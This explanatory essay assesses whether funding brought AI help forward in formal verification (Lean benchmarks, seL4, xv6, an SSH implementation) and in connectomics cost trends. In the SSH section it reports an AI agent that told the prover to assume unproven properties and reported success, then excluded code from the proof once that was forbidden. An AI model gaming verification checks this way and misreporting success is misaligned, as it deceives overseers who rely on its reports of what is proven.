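More recent work tries to formalise whole research papers. *Paper2Lean* (2026) points out that an agent must then keep its definitions consistent across many interdependent theorems, which is close to what Mathlib's maintainers do.

The most striking results come from OpenAI, which announced in August 2026 that an early version of Astra had solved ten problems in mathematics and computer science that had been open for at least a decade. Quartz (2026) reported that the Lean proofs contained no instance of "sorry", the word that marks a missing step. According to an OpenAI statement quoted in thezvi's *OpenAI's Unreleased Model Astra Solves Ten Major Open Mathematics Problems*, finding the ten solutions took about $2,000 worth of tokens at the prices OpenAI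 charged for Sol. That figure doesn't cover the Lean proofs. The statement credits the model with formalising the arguments, but OpenAI's *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science* says that the company's staff "helped prepare the manuscripts and formalize the proofs". It is hard to tell how much human work was still needed.

Checking that a Lean file has no "sorry" is also a fairly weak test. A file with no gaps can still assume an extra axiom or define a familiar term in a nonstandard way. Arnal and colleagues guard against this by confirming that each solution proves exactly the original statement from permitted axioms, then running it through a second, independent checker. OpenAI published its files, so outsiders can apply the same tests to them.

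In October 2026, OpenAI's *Sharing AI progress in mathematics* presented a much larger collection of work by an unreleased model, with 722 manuscripts, many accompanied by Lean proofs. The Next Web reported OpenAI's warning that results without formal proofs could contain errors. Lean is clearly useful here, because nobody could referee 722 papers quickly. But its usefulness here, like the Olympiad medals, is no evidence that grants made Lean useful sooner.

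Arnal and colleagues cite work by Josef Urban that produced 130,000 lines of formal topology in two weeks using Megalodon, a proof assistant with far fewer users than Lean. Large-scale formalisation evidently doesn't require the most popular system, though Urban might have needed fewer lines or less time with a library like Mathlib to build on.

### From tasks solved to months gained

The experiments that add or remove a tool all compare two conditions at one date. They can show that a model solves 24 tasks without a build tool and 37 with it, but the argument for early investment depends on how much sooner AI can help with the research. A rough way to convert the gain from a tool into time is to estimate how long new models take to produce a similar gain.

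AutoformBench tested Claude Opus 4.8, released on 28 May 2026, and Claude Opus 5, released 57 days later on 24 July. At the same "high" effort setting, Opus 4.8 solved 150 tasks and Opus 5 solved 204. At its maximum setting, Opus 5 solved 211 tasks in the researchers' own simple scaffold and 218 in Claude Code. At the pace of the two Opus releases, those seven extra tasks correspond to about a week of model progress. Even that difference could easily be chance, since Opus 5 solved 20 tasks only in Claude Code and 13 only in the simple scaffold.

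The build tool looks more valuable. Without it, Gemini solved 12 to 14 fewer of 72 tasks. The same share of all 341 tasks would be around 60, or roughly two months of progress at the same pace.

These conversions give a sense of scale, but they don't measure what any investment achieved. The pace comes from a single pair of models, and OpenAI's models gained 80 tasks in the 56 days between Sol and Astra. Losing a build tool is also the wrong comparison, because Lean users would have had one without any recent grant. A grant usually makes an existing tool somewhat better, which may help far less than having the tool at all. The conversion doesn't work at all for access to the checker, because models without it solved almost nothing and no later model's progress could substitute for it.

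A better experiment would vary the library as well as the model. Researchers could delete everything added to Mathlib in the past year, then give several models the same tasks with the full and reduced versions. Suppose Opus 4.8 with the full library and Opus 5 with the reduced one both solve 45 per cent. A year of library growth would then have helped as much as about 57 days of model progress on those tasks. Deleting recent material is fairer than using last year's release, because newer models would make mistakes with its old names and file locations, much as Gemini did with the new ones. The models might still reproduce some of the deleted theorems from training, which would make the library seem less useful than it was.

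Researchers could use the same method to evaluate a particular grant. If the Mathlib Initiative kept a list of the contributions its paid reviewers had handled, researchers could delete those contributions and whatever depends on them to measure how much AI systems use that part of the library today. To estimate how many months the grant gained, they would also need to know when volunteers would have reviewed the same work.

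## From machine-checked proofs to guarantees about AI systems

AI systems write formal proofs far faster than they did in 2024, but how much this helps provable safety depends on what the proofs are about. A mathematician who proves a theorem has the result they wanted. A programmer also needs a good specification, and anyone who wants to guarantee limits on what an AI system does in the physical world needs both a good specification and an accurate world model.

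Software offers the best evidence, because people verified substantial programs by hand before AI could help much.

### What people proved by hand

The developers of the seL4 microkernel proved that its C code behaves as an abstract specification requires. *Towards Real-World Industrial-Scale Verification* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) reports that the kernel has 8,700 lines of C, the proofs have roughly 200,000 lines, and the original effort took about 20 person-years. *Neuro-Symbolic Proof Generation for Scaling Systems Software Verification* (He, Li and colleagues, 2026) reports that the simplest abstract specification has about 3,000 lines. The verified kernel runs on a single processor core, and the proof does not cover devices that write to memory without going through the processor.

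DARPA's HACMS programme tested high-assurance software against attackers. *The HACMS program* (Fisher, Launchbury and Richards, 2017) describes how it began by giving professional hackers six weeks with the vehicles and their source code. The hackers found serious vulnerabilities in every vehicle. For example, they could take over a quadcopter in flight and crash its operator's computer.

Researchers then spent 16 months replacing most of the quadcopter's software with about 80,000 lines of high-assurance code. They proved that the new software was free of memory errors and would drop any message that was malformed or lacked the right credentials. They also proved that the motor controller would eventually act on every valid message that reached the quadcopter. The hackers got another six weeks with the full source code and could not break in.

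This comparison is unusually good because the attackers had the same amount of time and the same access to the code both times. But the original quadcopter had almost no security, so checking credentials and using a memory-safe language would have stopped many attacks even without proofs. Neither assessment included attacks on the hardware.

None of the proofs covered where the quadcopter flew. As *UAV Resilience Against Stealthy Attacks* (2025) points out, a harmful command would still get through if it was well-formed. Someone with stolen credentials could order the quadcopter into a crowd, and the third proof would guarantee that the motors carried out the command. The autopilot was also never widely used.

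### How far AI has cut the labour

Researchers have tested AI on seL4 theorems that humans had already proved. A small model trained by Zhang and colleagues proved 52 per cent of 660 theorems, and He and colleagues reached 78 per cent on a larger set by combining a small model with a search procedure. But He and colleagues' system did best on short proofs and managed only about 20 per cent of those longer than ten lines, so the theorems it proved account for only 36 per cent of the lines in the human proofs.

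He and colleagues also estimate that their system would save experts 71 per cent of the effort of writing proofs. They gave the system the opening lines of each human proof and recorded how many it needed before it could finish. They didn't time any experts, who would have to find those opening lines themselves. People had also already divided the proof of the kernel's correctness into more than 29,000 theorems, which was probably a large part of the original work.

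A whole project is a better test. In *Extending concurrent separation logic to the hardware level*, Kaashoek and Zeldovich (2026) describe directing Claude Code agents to verify xv6, a small teaching operating system whose kernel has 6,657 lines of code. The two MIT researchers started with only an idea and finished in 102 days. They spent less than $3,000 on AI subscriptions, plus the cost of rented computers. The agents wrote nearly 1.3 million lines in the proof assistant Rocq, and the work uncovered 11 bugs in xv6.

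If both researchers worked on all 102 days, that is about 0.56 person-years, or 1/36 of the effort seL4 took. The comparison is rough because the proofs differ. The xv6 proof covers several cores and goes down to the bytes of the compiled kernel, while seL4's first proof stopped at the C code. But seL4's developers later proved confidentiality, and the xv6 theorem doesn't rule out one process leaking data to another. The agents could also build on Iris, an existing framework for reasoning about concurrent programs, and on a formal model of the processor that the processor's standards body had already adopted.

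The proof has also become easier to maintain. Any change to the xv6 source alters the compiled bytes and breaks parts of the proof, but in the 25 updates the researchers could time, the agents typically repaired it in 35 minutes. An agent later translated the entire project from Rocq to Lean with much less supervision than the original needed. Because switching is easier, funders can worry less about backing the wrong proof assistant, but they also can't count on users staying with the right one.

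Other results support this. In *SafeJIT* (2026), agents guided by one researcher took four weeks to write and verify a just-in-time compiler, which turns a program into machine code while the program runs. Agents are less reliable when they have little time and no guidance. In *Vero* (2026), they had 90 minutes to verify whole software repositories and fully succeeded in 82 of 344 runs.

*Harnessing Code Agents for Automatic Software Verification* (2026) calls the effort of manual proof the main obstacle to using verified software in everyday engineering. If so, AI has already brought the software part of provable safety closer.

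### What takes the time now

Kaashoek and Zeldovich found that changing existing specifications was the slowest part of the work, because many files depended on each one and problems appeared one at a time. Strengthening the specifications for a theorem about what appears on the user's screen took many revisions of about an hour each. Several times, an agent spent days adding lemmas without getting closer to a proof. Each time, the researchers concluded that they hadn't understood the problem well enough to state it, so they discarded the work and started again with a more precise goal.

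Near the end, the researchers discovered that their theorem about surviving crashes was vacuous. It assumed that after every restart the disk would hold a fresh copy of the original files rather than whatever the crash had left, so a kernel that scrambled the disk in every crash could have satisfied it. An agent had recorded the problem in a long design document, but the researchers learned of it only when they asked whether the work was finished.

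People need to read about 4,600 lines of definitions, plus more than 21,000 lines for the processor model, to judge whether the final theorem means what they want. Writing proofs faster doesn't shorten either.

The hardware model had its own errors. The researchers ran 77 tests on three reference implementations and found 35 discrepancies with the model. For instance, the model's disk always handled requests in order, but the disk in a widely used emulator could reorder them. The researchers had to correct the model and redo part of the proof. This was a favourable case for world modelling because people had designed every part of the machine and most of the processor model already existed.

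### A proof that missed the point

Software for SSH, the remote-access protocol, shows that proofs can come to take little effort even when no one has stated the right property to prove. *The Prover Is the Judge* (Philipp, 2026) describes how AI agents wrote and verified a collection of security software for the German company secunet. One encryption component took about six hours of supervision, compared with six weeks for a junior developer working by hand. Philipp offers this single comparison only as an illustration.

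The agents' SSH code passed all 1,190 of its proof checks and then failed on the first encrypted message it exchanged with OpenSSH, an independent implementation. SSH makes each session key by joining four values in a fixed order and hashing the result:

- Correct: HASH(K, H, X, session ID)
- The agent's version: HASH(K, X, H, session ID)

The opening exchange appeared to work because it depends on H but not on the finished keys. The proofs ruled out run-time errors, such as reading beyond the end of a buffer, but swapping two inputs doesn't cause one, and nobody had specified what the key should be.

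The SSH standard gives the order, so the missing property is easy to state once someone notices it is missing. Noticing the gap is harder, and here a second implementation exposed it. A company verifying the first AI controller for a new kind of chemical plant may have neither a standard nor a second implementation to compare it with.

The agent also exploited weak checks. When it couldn't prove some properties of another component, it told the prover to assume them and reported success. A human reviewer caught this and Philipp forbade it, but the agent later excluded pieces of code from the proof instead. Banning exclusions wasn't practical because some code legitimately needs them.

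### Turning intentions into specifications

Lahiri (2026), in *Intent Formalization*, calls validating specifications the central bottleneck for reliable AI-written code, because only the user can say whether a specification is right. Suppose a user asks for a program that removes duplicates from the list [1, 2, 3, 2, 4]. They might want [1, 2, 3, 4], which keeps one copy of each number, or [1, 3, 4], which drops any number that appeared more than once. AI can write a correct program and proof for either, but better proof search won't reveal which one the user meant.

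Experts also misjudge specifications. Reviewers gave a "strong" rating to an AI-written specification for a program that finds the elements two lists have in common. The specification required only that every element of the result appear in both lists and that no element appear twice, so a program that always returns an empty list would satisfy it.

An automated test can find such gaps by checking whether a specification rejects wrong answers. If the lists are 1, 2, 3 and 2, 3, 4, the right answer is 2, 3. A tester might try four wrong ones:

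| Wrong answer | Reviewers' "strong" specification | Corrected specification |
|---|---|---|
| Empty list | Accepts | Rejects |
| 2 | Accepts | Rejects |
| 2, 4 | Rejects | Rejects |
| 2, 2, 3 | Rejects | Rejects |

The first specification catches two of the four errors. The corrected one, which also requires every shared element to appear in the result, catches all four. Someone has to supply right answers for the method to work, and it finds only the gaps that the chosen wrong answers expose.

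Another approach is to ask the user about cases where plausible programs disagree. Lahiri reports a study of 15 professional developers in which a tool that does this raised the share of AI-written code they judged correctly from 40 to 84 per cent. This result, like most in this area, comes from small, self-contained tasks. Lahiri lists machine-learning pipelines among the systems for which it is still unclear what it would mean to specify the output.

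AI can draft specifications cheaply. *SpecAgent* (2026) reports an average cost of about 62 cents, and contrasts its running time with the five months people spent specifying and verifying one parser, although this compares a benchmark run with a whole project. But someone still has to decide whether a draft is right. *AI with Authority, from Application to Silicon* (2026) similarly argues that generative AI has made candidate proofs easier to produce but does not, by itself, reduce the work needed to trust them.

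### Objections about the physical world

Critics of guaranteed safe AI say that such problems get much worse outside software, because proofs apply to symbols and nobody has an adequate model of the world. Dalrymple and colleagues want a DNA synthesis machine to make a sequence only if given a proof that the risk of harmful use is below some bound. This would require predicting what an arbitrary sequence might do in a human body. They acknowledge that even a perfect model of physics wouldn't be enough, since whether a molecule is toxic also depends on the state of the cells it meets. They propose inferring that state from data and making conservative assumptions about what remains unknown.

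Omohundro, replying to critics on the LessWrong forum in 2024, argued that physicists already have a theory that covers everyday phenomena, and that engineers have precise models of gears, fluids and circuits. He also pointed out that people can prove limits on a system without simulating it. His example is a weight on a spring, with mass *m*, stiffness *k*, displacement *x* and velocity *v*. The equation of motion is:

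m d²x/dt² = −kx

The total energy is E = ½mv² + ½kx². Its rate of change is v(m d²x/dt² + kx), which is zero by the equation of motion, so the energy never changes. Since ½kx² can't exceed E, the displacement can't exceed √(2E/k). With a stiffness of 200 newtons per metre and an energy of one joule, the weight stays within 10 centimetres of its resting point as long as no outside force acts on it.

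This is a good reply for machines, especially if engineers follow Omohundro's advice and design them to be easy to verify. It is much weaker for DNA, because the laws that govern atoms don't provide a simple quantity, like the energy of the spring, that separates harmful sequences from harmless ones.

Even a good model of a machine can leave out the physical effect that an attacker exploits. In a Rowhammer attack, a program reads certain memory cells so often that nearby bits flip, which shouldn't happen according to the digital model of the chip. Omohundro wants engineers to model the underlying electronics too, and wants AI to rewrite programs so that they provably avoid the dangerous access patterns. That may work for a known attack, but engineers can't add an effect to the model until somebody discovers it.

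#### Guarantees that rest on estimates

Another objection is that any guarantee about a physical system is an estimate. Omohundro accepts that certainty is often impossible and would instead prove a bound on the probability of failure, but that bound still depends on measurements. If a sensor completes *n* independent trials without failing, engineers can be 95 per cent confident that its chance of failure per trial is below about 3/*n*. To show with that confidence that the chance is below one in a million, they need about three million trials without a failure, however good their proof software is.

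Proof can reduce the testing needed by combining results for separate parts. If two sensors fail independently, each once in 1,000 trials, they will fail together once in a million, and engineers can establish each sensor's rate with a few thousand trials. But an attacker may find a way to make both fail at once. Omohundro says the models must account for adversaries who can influence events that otherwise look random.

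Better proof search can tighten bounds. If *x* lies between 0 and 1, a crude method treats the two terms of *x* − *x* separately and bounds the result between −1 and 1. A better proof shows that it is always 0. A crude bound could make a safe controller look dangerous, and AI that finds better proofs could fix that without new data.

#### Specifications nobody can write

Harm that nobody can define is the hardest case for proof. Whether a chatbot's answer misinforms people may depend on who repeats it and in what context, and even a genuine photograph can mislead. Omohundro would start instead with software, cryptography and the hardware that AI runs on. He would try to prove things about the simpler program that a large neural network writes for a dangerous task, rather than about the network itself.

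With this approach, people don't have to understand the AI, but they still have to write the requirements. A rule strict enough to stop a chatbot from giving any misinformation might also block most useful answers.

The table gives a judgement of where faster proof search would help most.

| Obstacle | What would remove it | Help from faster proof search |
|---|---|---|
| Code contains errors that tests miss | Proof against a good specification | Large |
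| A bound is too loose to be useful | A better argument about the same model | Large |
| The model leaves something out | Measurements and tests on real equipment | Small, when a failed proof exposes the gap |
| Nobody knows how often a part fails | Trials in realistic conditions | Small |
| Nobody can define the harm | A definition people accept | Very small |
| The device differs from the one in the proof | Inspection and secure manufacturing | None |

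In August 2024, Omohundro reported that several experts expected AI to prove theorems at the level of someone with a doctorate by 2026. He thought this would "open the floodgates" to safety applications. The experts' forecast looks roughly right. But xv6, the just-in-time compiler and the SSH program are all software, and the work on them did little to make DNA synthesis or chatbots easier to specify.

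### What investors should count as progress

The same improvement in proof-writing can help one project a great deal and another hardly at all. The figures below are invented, and are for projects that do their three kinds of work one after another.

| | Network server | Factory robot |
|---|---|---|
| Writing the specification | 2 months | 10 months |
| Building and testing the world model | 2 months | 10 months |
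| Writing the proofs | 20 months | 4 months |
| Total | 24 months | 24 months |
| Total with proofs 20 times as fast | 5 months | 20.2 months |
| Total with proofs 40 times as fast | 4.5 months | 20.1 months |

Paying for the first twentyfold speedup lets the server project finish 19 months sooner and the robot project less than four months sooner. Doubling the speed again saves about two more weeks on the server and three days on the robot. Scores on proof benchmarks would rise in both cases, so they can't show which project came closer to completion.

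The three kinds of work partly overlap. Kaashoek and Zeldovich sometimes asked agents to prove a specification they expected to be faulty, because they could learn from the failed proof what was wrong with it. Another failed proof exposed an error in the official processor model, which let one core restore access to memory just after another core had withdrawn that access. Easier proving therefore speeds up specification and modelling when the fault makes a proof fail. It helps less with faults like the vacuous crash theorem or the swapped SSH inputs, where the proofs succeeded.

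The processor model is also the best example here of an early investment that was ready when AI needed it. The agents could use it immediately, while the researchers had to build models of the shared memory and devices themselves. Funders could pay for similar models of sensors, motors and grid equipment, and for tests that compare them with the real hardware. They could also pay for second implementations of important protocols, or for tools that help people audit specifications, as ARIA is doing.

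Some of this work may also become easy. Kaashoek and Zeldovich found that the most capable models were good at keeping specifications meaningful, while weaker ones were adequate only for individual proofs. A tool for drafting specifications could therefore lose its value as quickly as a specialised prover. Measurements of how real equipment fails are a safer investment, for the same reason that recordings from living animals are.

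## What the cost of brain mapping shows

Cost estimates for connectomics go back to before AI could help. Zanichelli and colleagues estimate that the first connectome, published for the roundworm *C. elegans* in 1986, cost about $16,500 per neuron. Recent work on larval zebrafish costs about $100 per neuron, a 165-fold fall. AI tracing certainly contributed, but it is much less clear whether funders made the technology arrive sooner.

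### What the cost series measures

The figures are best estimates, in 2025 dollars, of the full cost of making a map, from preparing the tissue to proofreading. Zanichelli and colleagues estimated costs for three major projects, on the worm, the fruit fly and the zebrafish, and asked experts about current costs. The series therefore has only a few points, and the main ones come from different animals.

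The worm has about 300 neurons, and its map cost about $5 million and took 15 years. The team tried a computer with 64 kilobytes of memory, found it inadequate, and traced the neurons on printed images with coloured pens. A zebrafish larva has about 100,000 neurons, so mapping them at $100 each would cost about $10 million. That is twice the cost of the worm map for more than 300 times as many neurons.

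The zebrafish figure is partly a forecast, because proofreading was still under way when the 2025 report came out. In a 2026 essay for Asimov Press, Maximilian Schons expected one of the zebrafish maps to be ready that year. He put the cost of that work since 2019 at more than $10 million, which includes recording the live fish's brain activity. Schons co-led the 2025 report, so the two sources are not independent.

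Some neurons also take more work to map than others. Imaging costs depend mostly on the volume of tissue, and proofreading costs on how far each neuron's branches extend. Dividing brain volume by the number of neurons gives a rough idea of how the work per neuron differs between species.

| Animal | Neurons | Brain volume | Volume per neuron |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fruit fly | 140,000 | 0.04 mm³ | About 290 µm³ |
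| Zebrafish larva | 100,000 | 0.08 mm³ | 800 µm³ |
| Mouse | 70 million | 500 mm³ | About 7,100 µm³ |

At $100 per neuron, a mouse map would cost $7 billion. At the zebrafish's cost per cubic millimetre, about $125 million, it would cost more than $60 billion. Neither is a good forecast, but the gap shows how much the estimate depends on the choice of unit. For rodents, Asimov Press puts proofreading alone at about $1,000 per neuron, so the series would end with a sharp rise if its last entry were a mouse instead of a fish.

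### How proofreading works

Software first has to align the images and trace the neurons through them. An axon, the long fibre that carries a neuron's output, crosses 50,000 images in one millimetre if the images are 20 nanometres apart. Zanichelli and colleagues report that recent software leaves as few as 0.06 per cent of neighbouring image pairs misaligned. At that rate, one millimetre of axon would still pass through about 30 misalignments. Most may do no harm, but a single bad one can make the software lose track of the rest of the axon.

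The software then groups points in the images into neurons. Its mistakes are either splits, which break one neuron into pieces, or merges, which join parts of different neurons. A proofreader checks a traced neuron for branches that stop abruptly and for shapes that no single neuron would have. At a split, they scroll through the images until they find the fragment that continues the branch, and attach it. At a merge, they find where the two neurons touch and separate them. They repeat this until every branch reaches a natural end.

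A small mistake can spoil a large part of the map. Suppose an axon makes 1,000 synapses, and the software loses track of it just past the cell body. The map will then show a neuron with no outputs, and 1,000 synapses from an unidentified source.

Larger neurons offer more chances for such mistakes. If errors occur at random, on average once every *L* millimetres, the chance that the software traces *x* millimetres without an error is:

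P = e^(−x/L)

If the software made one error every 5 millimetres on average, it would trace 82 per cent of 1-millimetre neurons correctly, but only 14 per cent of 10-millimetre neurons. It would have to be ten times as accurate to trace 82 per cent of the longer neurons correctly. These lengths are invented, but they show why software that works well on a fly can leave many errors to correct in a mouse, whose neurons are longer.

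The recorded hours differ at least as much as the sizes of the neurons.

| Project | Task | Human time per neuron |
|---|---|---|
| Fruit fly, 2018 | Tracing by hand | 11.2 hours |
| Fruit fly, FlyWire | Correcting AI traces | 20 to 30 minutes |
| Human cortex sample | Correcting AI traces | More than 3.5 hours |
| Mouse cortex | Correcting the nearby axon branches of one pyramidal cell | About 40 hours |

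The human figure probably understates the work for a whole neuron, because the sample was a slab 170 micrometres thick and proofreaders could follow only the part of each neuron inside it. The first release contained about 16,000 neurons and other cells, of which proofreaders had finished 104. The mouse figure probably overstates the work for a typical neuron, because pyramidal cells have long, fine axons and are among the hardest neurons to trace. It also comes from one expert's personal communication to Zanichelli and colleagues. At $10 an hour, 40 hours costs $400, although a customer of a reconstruction service might pay $500 to $1,000.

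### Wellcome's estimate for a mouse

*Scaling up connectomics*, a 2023 report from the British health research charity Wellcome, recommended a whole mouse connectome as a goal for the next 10 to 15 years. It estimated that proofreading alone might take about 100,000 person-years with the technology of the time. According to Asimov Press, Wellcome estimated that imaging would cost $200–300 million, with 20 electron microscopes running for about five years, and that proofreading would cost $7–21 billion. The whole project could take up to 17 years.

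E11 Bio (2024), a non-profit that develops brain-mapping methods, adapted these figures and included $400 million a year for two years of alignment and segmentation, the step in which software separates the neurons. It says proofreading is more than 95 per cent of the total cost, but the share is between 86 and 95 per cent when its own $800 million for software is counted.

Proofreading dominates the cost because the human work grows with the number and size of neurons. A microscope can run day and night, and the same software can trace every neuron, but a person has to fix each remaining error. In the fly, proofreading was probably a much smaller share of the cost. FlyWire, the consortium that mapped the adult fly brain, spent 33 person-years on it. At an assumed $100,000 per person-year, that is $3.3 million, or about $24 per neuron, compared with the total of $100 per neuron that the same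 essay gives for small animals such as flies.

Wellcome's estimate also assumes that most mouse neurons are fairly easy to correct. Its 100,000 person-years, at 2,000 working hours a year, is just under three hours per neuron. If every neuron took 40 hours, the job would take 1.4 million person-years. The lower average is plausible because many neurons are much smaller than cortical pyramidal cells. In humans, for instance, about 80 per cent of neurons are in the cerebellum, which makes up only a tenth of the brain's volume. But a modest error in the assumed average would change the budget by billions of dollars. Zanichelli and colleagues say only that proofreading a mouse brain could cost "upwards of $1 billion".

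### Which spending came before which savings

The fly provides the best evidence on what reduced the labor of tracing, because two groups worked on images of the same brain. In 2018 Zheng and colleagues published images of a whole adult female brain and traced 120 neurons by hand. At 11.2 hours per neuron, tracing all 140,000 would have taken nearly 800 person-years. Princeton researchers later set up FlyWire, which started from AI traces. UKRI's *First map of every neuron in an adult fly brain* describes a consortium of 287 researchers at more than 76 laboratories, helped by public volunteers.

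FlyWire's 33 person-years come to about 28 minutes per neuron, 1/24 of the time it took to trace one by hand. Better microscopes can't explain this saving, because the images already existed. The comparison is imperfect because the 120 neurons may not have been typical and the two groups may not have traced each neuron equally thoroughly.

Automated segmentation does not seem to explain the whole saving either. In 2020 another team used it to map more than 22,000 neurons in part of a different fly's brain, and still needed 50 to 100 person-years of proofreading, or roughly 4.5 to 9 hours per neuron. Some of the later improvement may have come from better proofreading tools, such as suggested corrections and libraries of known neuron shapes, and from organising hundreds of people to work on one map.

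Google contributed much of the segmentation software. Its flood-filling networks, which Januszewski and colleagues published in 2018, start at a point inside a neuron and work outwards, predicting which neighbouring points belong to the same cell. Google Research describes its mouse work as building on a decade of innovation in the field. Google also worked with Harvard on the human cortex sample, and segmenting it required thousands of Google's AI chips. With the Howard Hughes Medical Institute's Janelia campus and others, Google later mapped a male fly's entire central nervous system, which has more than 166,000 neurons.

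#### From a cubic millimetre of mouse to PATHFINDER

The MICrONS project, run by the US intelligence research agency IARPA, mapped a cubic millimetre of mouse visual cortex and recorded activity from the same tissue. The sample contains about 120,000 neurons, and software detected 523 million synapses in it. By 2025, proofreaders had fully corrected the reconstructions of only about 1,700 neurons. Zanichelli and colleagues give no budget for MICrONS, so readers can't calculate a saving per dollar from their figures.

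Proofreaders have since corrected similar axons about five times as efficiently in newer images of the mouse hippocampus. At that rate, the axon that cost $400 in MICrONS might now cost about $80. But both the imaging and the software had improved, and nobody has reported how much each contributed.

PATHFINDER, which Google released in May 2025, brought a much larger gain. It proposes many ways of joining fragments into neurons, and a second model looks at a larger area to judge whether each result is plausible. The second model should reject a neuron with an impossible bend or two cell bodies, for example, before a person has to look at it. In a preprint, Google's team reported an 84-fold increase in proofreading throughput. They measured this on high-quality images from one imaging method, so the gain may be smaller on older or damaged material. Missing slices are a major cause of tracing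 errors, and better software can't recover the missing data.

#### Expansion microscopy and barcodes

Expansion microscopy makes tissue swell until an ordinary light microscope can distinguish its synapses. With a version called LICONN, Tavakoli and colleagues (2025) imaged about 0.001 cubic millimetres of mouse brain in 6.5 hours on a standard microscope. At that speed, imaging 500 cubic millimetres would take about 75 such microscopes five years, even with no time lost to preparing tissue or repairs. These microscopes are much cheaper than the fastest electron microscopes, but the team did not show that the method would make mapping a whole brain cheaper, and they still proofread the traces by hand.

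LICONN is still a good example of early work being ready when a new technique needed it. Tavakoli and colleagues took their segmentation process, including flood-filling networks, directly from electron microscopy and reached similar accuracy. Without that software, they would have had to develop their own or wait for someone else to, and it is unknown how long that would have taken.

E11 Bio wants to make tracing errors easier to correct by giving each neuron a barcode made of proteins. If it used 25 proteins, each either present or absent in a given neuron, there would be 2²⁵ possible barcodes, or about 34 million. A mouse has 70 million neurons, so on average about two would share each barcode, and software could usually tell them apart by their location. If a damaged slice interrupted an axon, software could look for the same barcode on the other side.

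A virus usually delivers the barcode genes to neurons, but one promising intravenous virus cited by Zanichelli and colleagues reaches only 5 to 20 per cent of brain cells. Proteins can also spread unevenly within a neuron, so the far end of an axon may seem to have a different barcode from the cell body. The report describes E11 Bio's method as unproven at scale, and the method has no measured saving comparable to FlyWire's.

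### Plans for a whole mouse brain in 2026

The US National Institutes of Health launched BRAIN CONNECTS in 2023. According to Asimov Press, the programme aims to scan about a thirtieth of a mouse brain by 2028 and to build the infrastructure for a complete map by 2033. It may therefore not produce the complete map itself.

Google and Harvard are working to map the hippocampus, a region important for memory. *Documenting the mammalian brain using machine learning* (Capon, 2023) lists Cambridge, Johns Hopkins, MIT and Princeton among the partners. Google Research compares the project to the early years of the Human Genome Project, when scientists sequenced a small part of the genome while improving the technology for the rest. UKRI's *Scaling up connectomics at the MRC Laboratory of Molecular Biology* describes a British grant to move from the first vertebrate connectomes towards a mouse connectome.

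Schons is more ambitious. His Asimov Press essay describes a way to produce a whole mouse connectome in about five years for $100 million, using expansion microscopy, barcodes and PATHFINDER. Later in the essay, he estimates that a first mouse connectome would cost in the low hundreds of millions of dollars, if software can do nearly all the proofreading, and that further ones would cost tens of millions.

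PATHFINDER alone would not bring the cost down to $100 million. If its 84-fold gain applied to the whole mouse brain, the $7–21 billion that Wellcome estimates for proofreading would fall to about $80–250 million. The project would still need $200–300 million for imaging and, by E11 Bio's figures, $800 million for alignment and segmentation. The total would fall from $8–22 billion to a little over $1 billion, which is only seven to 16 times less because the other steps have not become cheaper. To reach $100 million, imaging, alignment and segmentation would also have to become at least ten times cheaper.

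The imaging estimate could also be too low. Zanichelli and colleagues calculate that 20 of the fastest electron microscopes would need about four years of continuous operation, or 700,000 machine-hours, to scan a mouse brain. They estimate that running such equipment costs $1,000 to $5,000 an hour. Even at the lowest rate, the scan would cost $700 million, more than twice Wellcome's upper figure, although a dedicated facility might run its machines more cheaply.

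The human work does look much more manageable, though it would still be a large project. Asimov Press reports that PATHFINDER can process about 67,200 cubic micrometres of tissue an hour. If that means an hour of a proofreader's time, a mouse brain would take about 3,700 person-years. Dividing Wellcome's 100,000 person-years by 84 gives about 1,200.

If proofreading is about to become this cheap, funders should probably delay most of it. At $1,000 per neuron, $100 million pays for correcting 100,000 mouse neurons now, but it would pay for 8.4 million after an 84-fold fall in cost. Imaging is a better use of early money because it takes years however good the software is, and later software can retrace the same images. Some proofreading is still worth paying for now, since developers need corrected neurons to train and test the next models.

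### Whether funding brought the AI help forward

Earlier spending most plausibly made AI useful sooner by paying people to produce training data. According to Asimov Press, PATHFINDER learned what real neurons look like from thousands of reconstructions that people had checked. Zanichelli and colleagues describe a cycle in which proofreading improves the software, which then reduces the need for proofreading.

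General progress in AI is a serious alternative explanation for the saving. Connectomics software uses neural networks, so its developers can use better designs and faster chips from the rest of AI. Sebastian Seung, one of FlyWire's leaders, told UKRI that advances in AI computing had made the whole-brain map possible. If so, a similar saving might have come almost as soon with much less connectomics funding.

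None of these sources separates the two explanations. *The state of brain emulation report 2025 launched*, an announcement on LessWrong, attributes the lower cost per neuron to a combination of faster microscopes, automated tissue handling and better algorithms. Zanichelli and colleagues think nobody can currently draw a precise trend for reconstruction methods, because studies differ in computing power, image quality and how much of each neuron they try to trace. They want future studies to report errors, human hours and computing per cubic micrometre.

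They also suggest measuring how proofreading software improves with more training data and larger models. That experiment would go a long way towards settling the question. Researchers could train an older and a newer network on the same images, once with 100 corrected neurons and once with 10,000, and then test all four versions on neurons that none of them had seen. The results might look like this, with invented numbers:

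| | 100 corrected neurons | 10,000 corrected neurons |
|---|---|---|
| Older network | 10 errors per neuron | 6 errors per neuron |
| Newer network | 5 errors per neuron | 1 error per neuron |

Here the extra data removes 40 per cent of the errors with the older network and 80 per cent with the newer one. Funding and general progress would have made each other more valuable, so no single percentage could describe the contribution of either. To express the result as time saved, researchers would also need to know when a network trained on only 100 neurons would reach one error per neuron. If that took another 18 months, the extra data would have saved 18 months.

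Funding may still have made more difference here than in automated theorem proving, because few companies have a commercial reason to pay people to correct a map of a fly's neurons. Google is an exception, and its work might have continued without much outside support. But it worked with Harvard and Janelia on brains that people had to prepare and image, with tracings that people had to proofread, and better general-purpose networks could not have supplied the images. Public and philanthropic money therefore probably made AI tracing useful sooner, though by an unknown number of months. The gain is limited to connectomics, because functionalisation would still have to be done even if the maps were free.

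## Estimates of how many months emulation could gain

The LessWrong essay on emulation and the AI transition estimates that spending $100 million before general AI would bring human emulation forward by eight or nine days. This estimate covers emulation as a whole, including functionalisation.

PulseAugur, an aggregator, gives the author's username as djbinder in its summary, *Whole brain emulation unlikely to aid AI transition, study finds*. This is very probably Damon Binder. On the Effective Altruism Forum, djbinder lists a physics doctorate, time at the Future of Humanity Institute and biosecurity research at the funder Open Philanthropy (now Coefficient Giving). MATS's profile page *Damon Binder* gives the same career for a senior researcher at Coefficient Giving.

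### What would still take time after general AI

Binder assumes that general AI comes first and asks how long emulation would then take with its help. Very capable AI could trace neurons, proofread maps and design experiments almost immediately. But it could not make cells grow faster, and it would still have to test the method on an animal before anyone tried it on a human, because scanning destroys the brain.

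| Step | Fast case | Slow case |
|---|---|---|
| Functionalisation | 3 months | 12 months |
| Scanning, emulating and checking a mouse | 2 months | 4 months |
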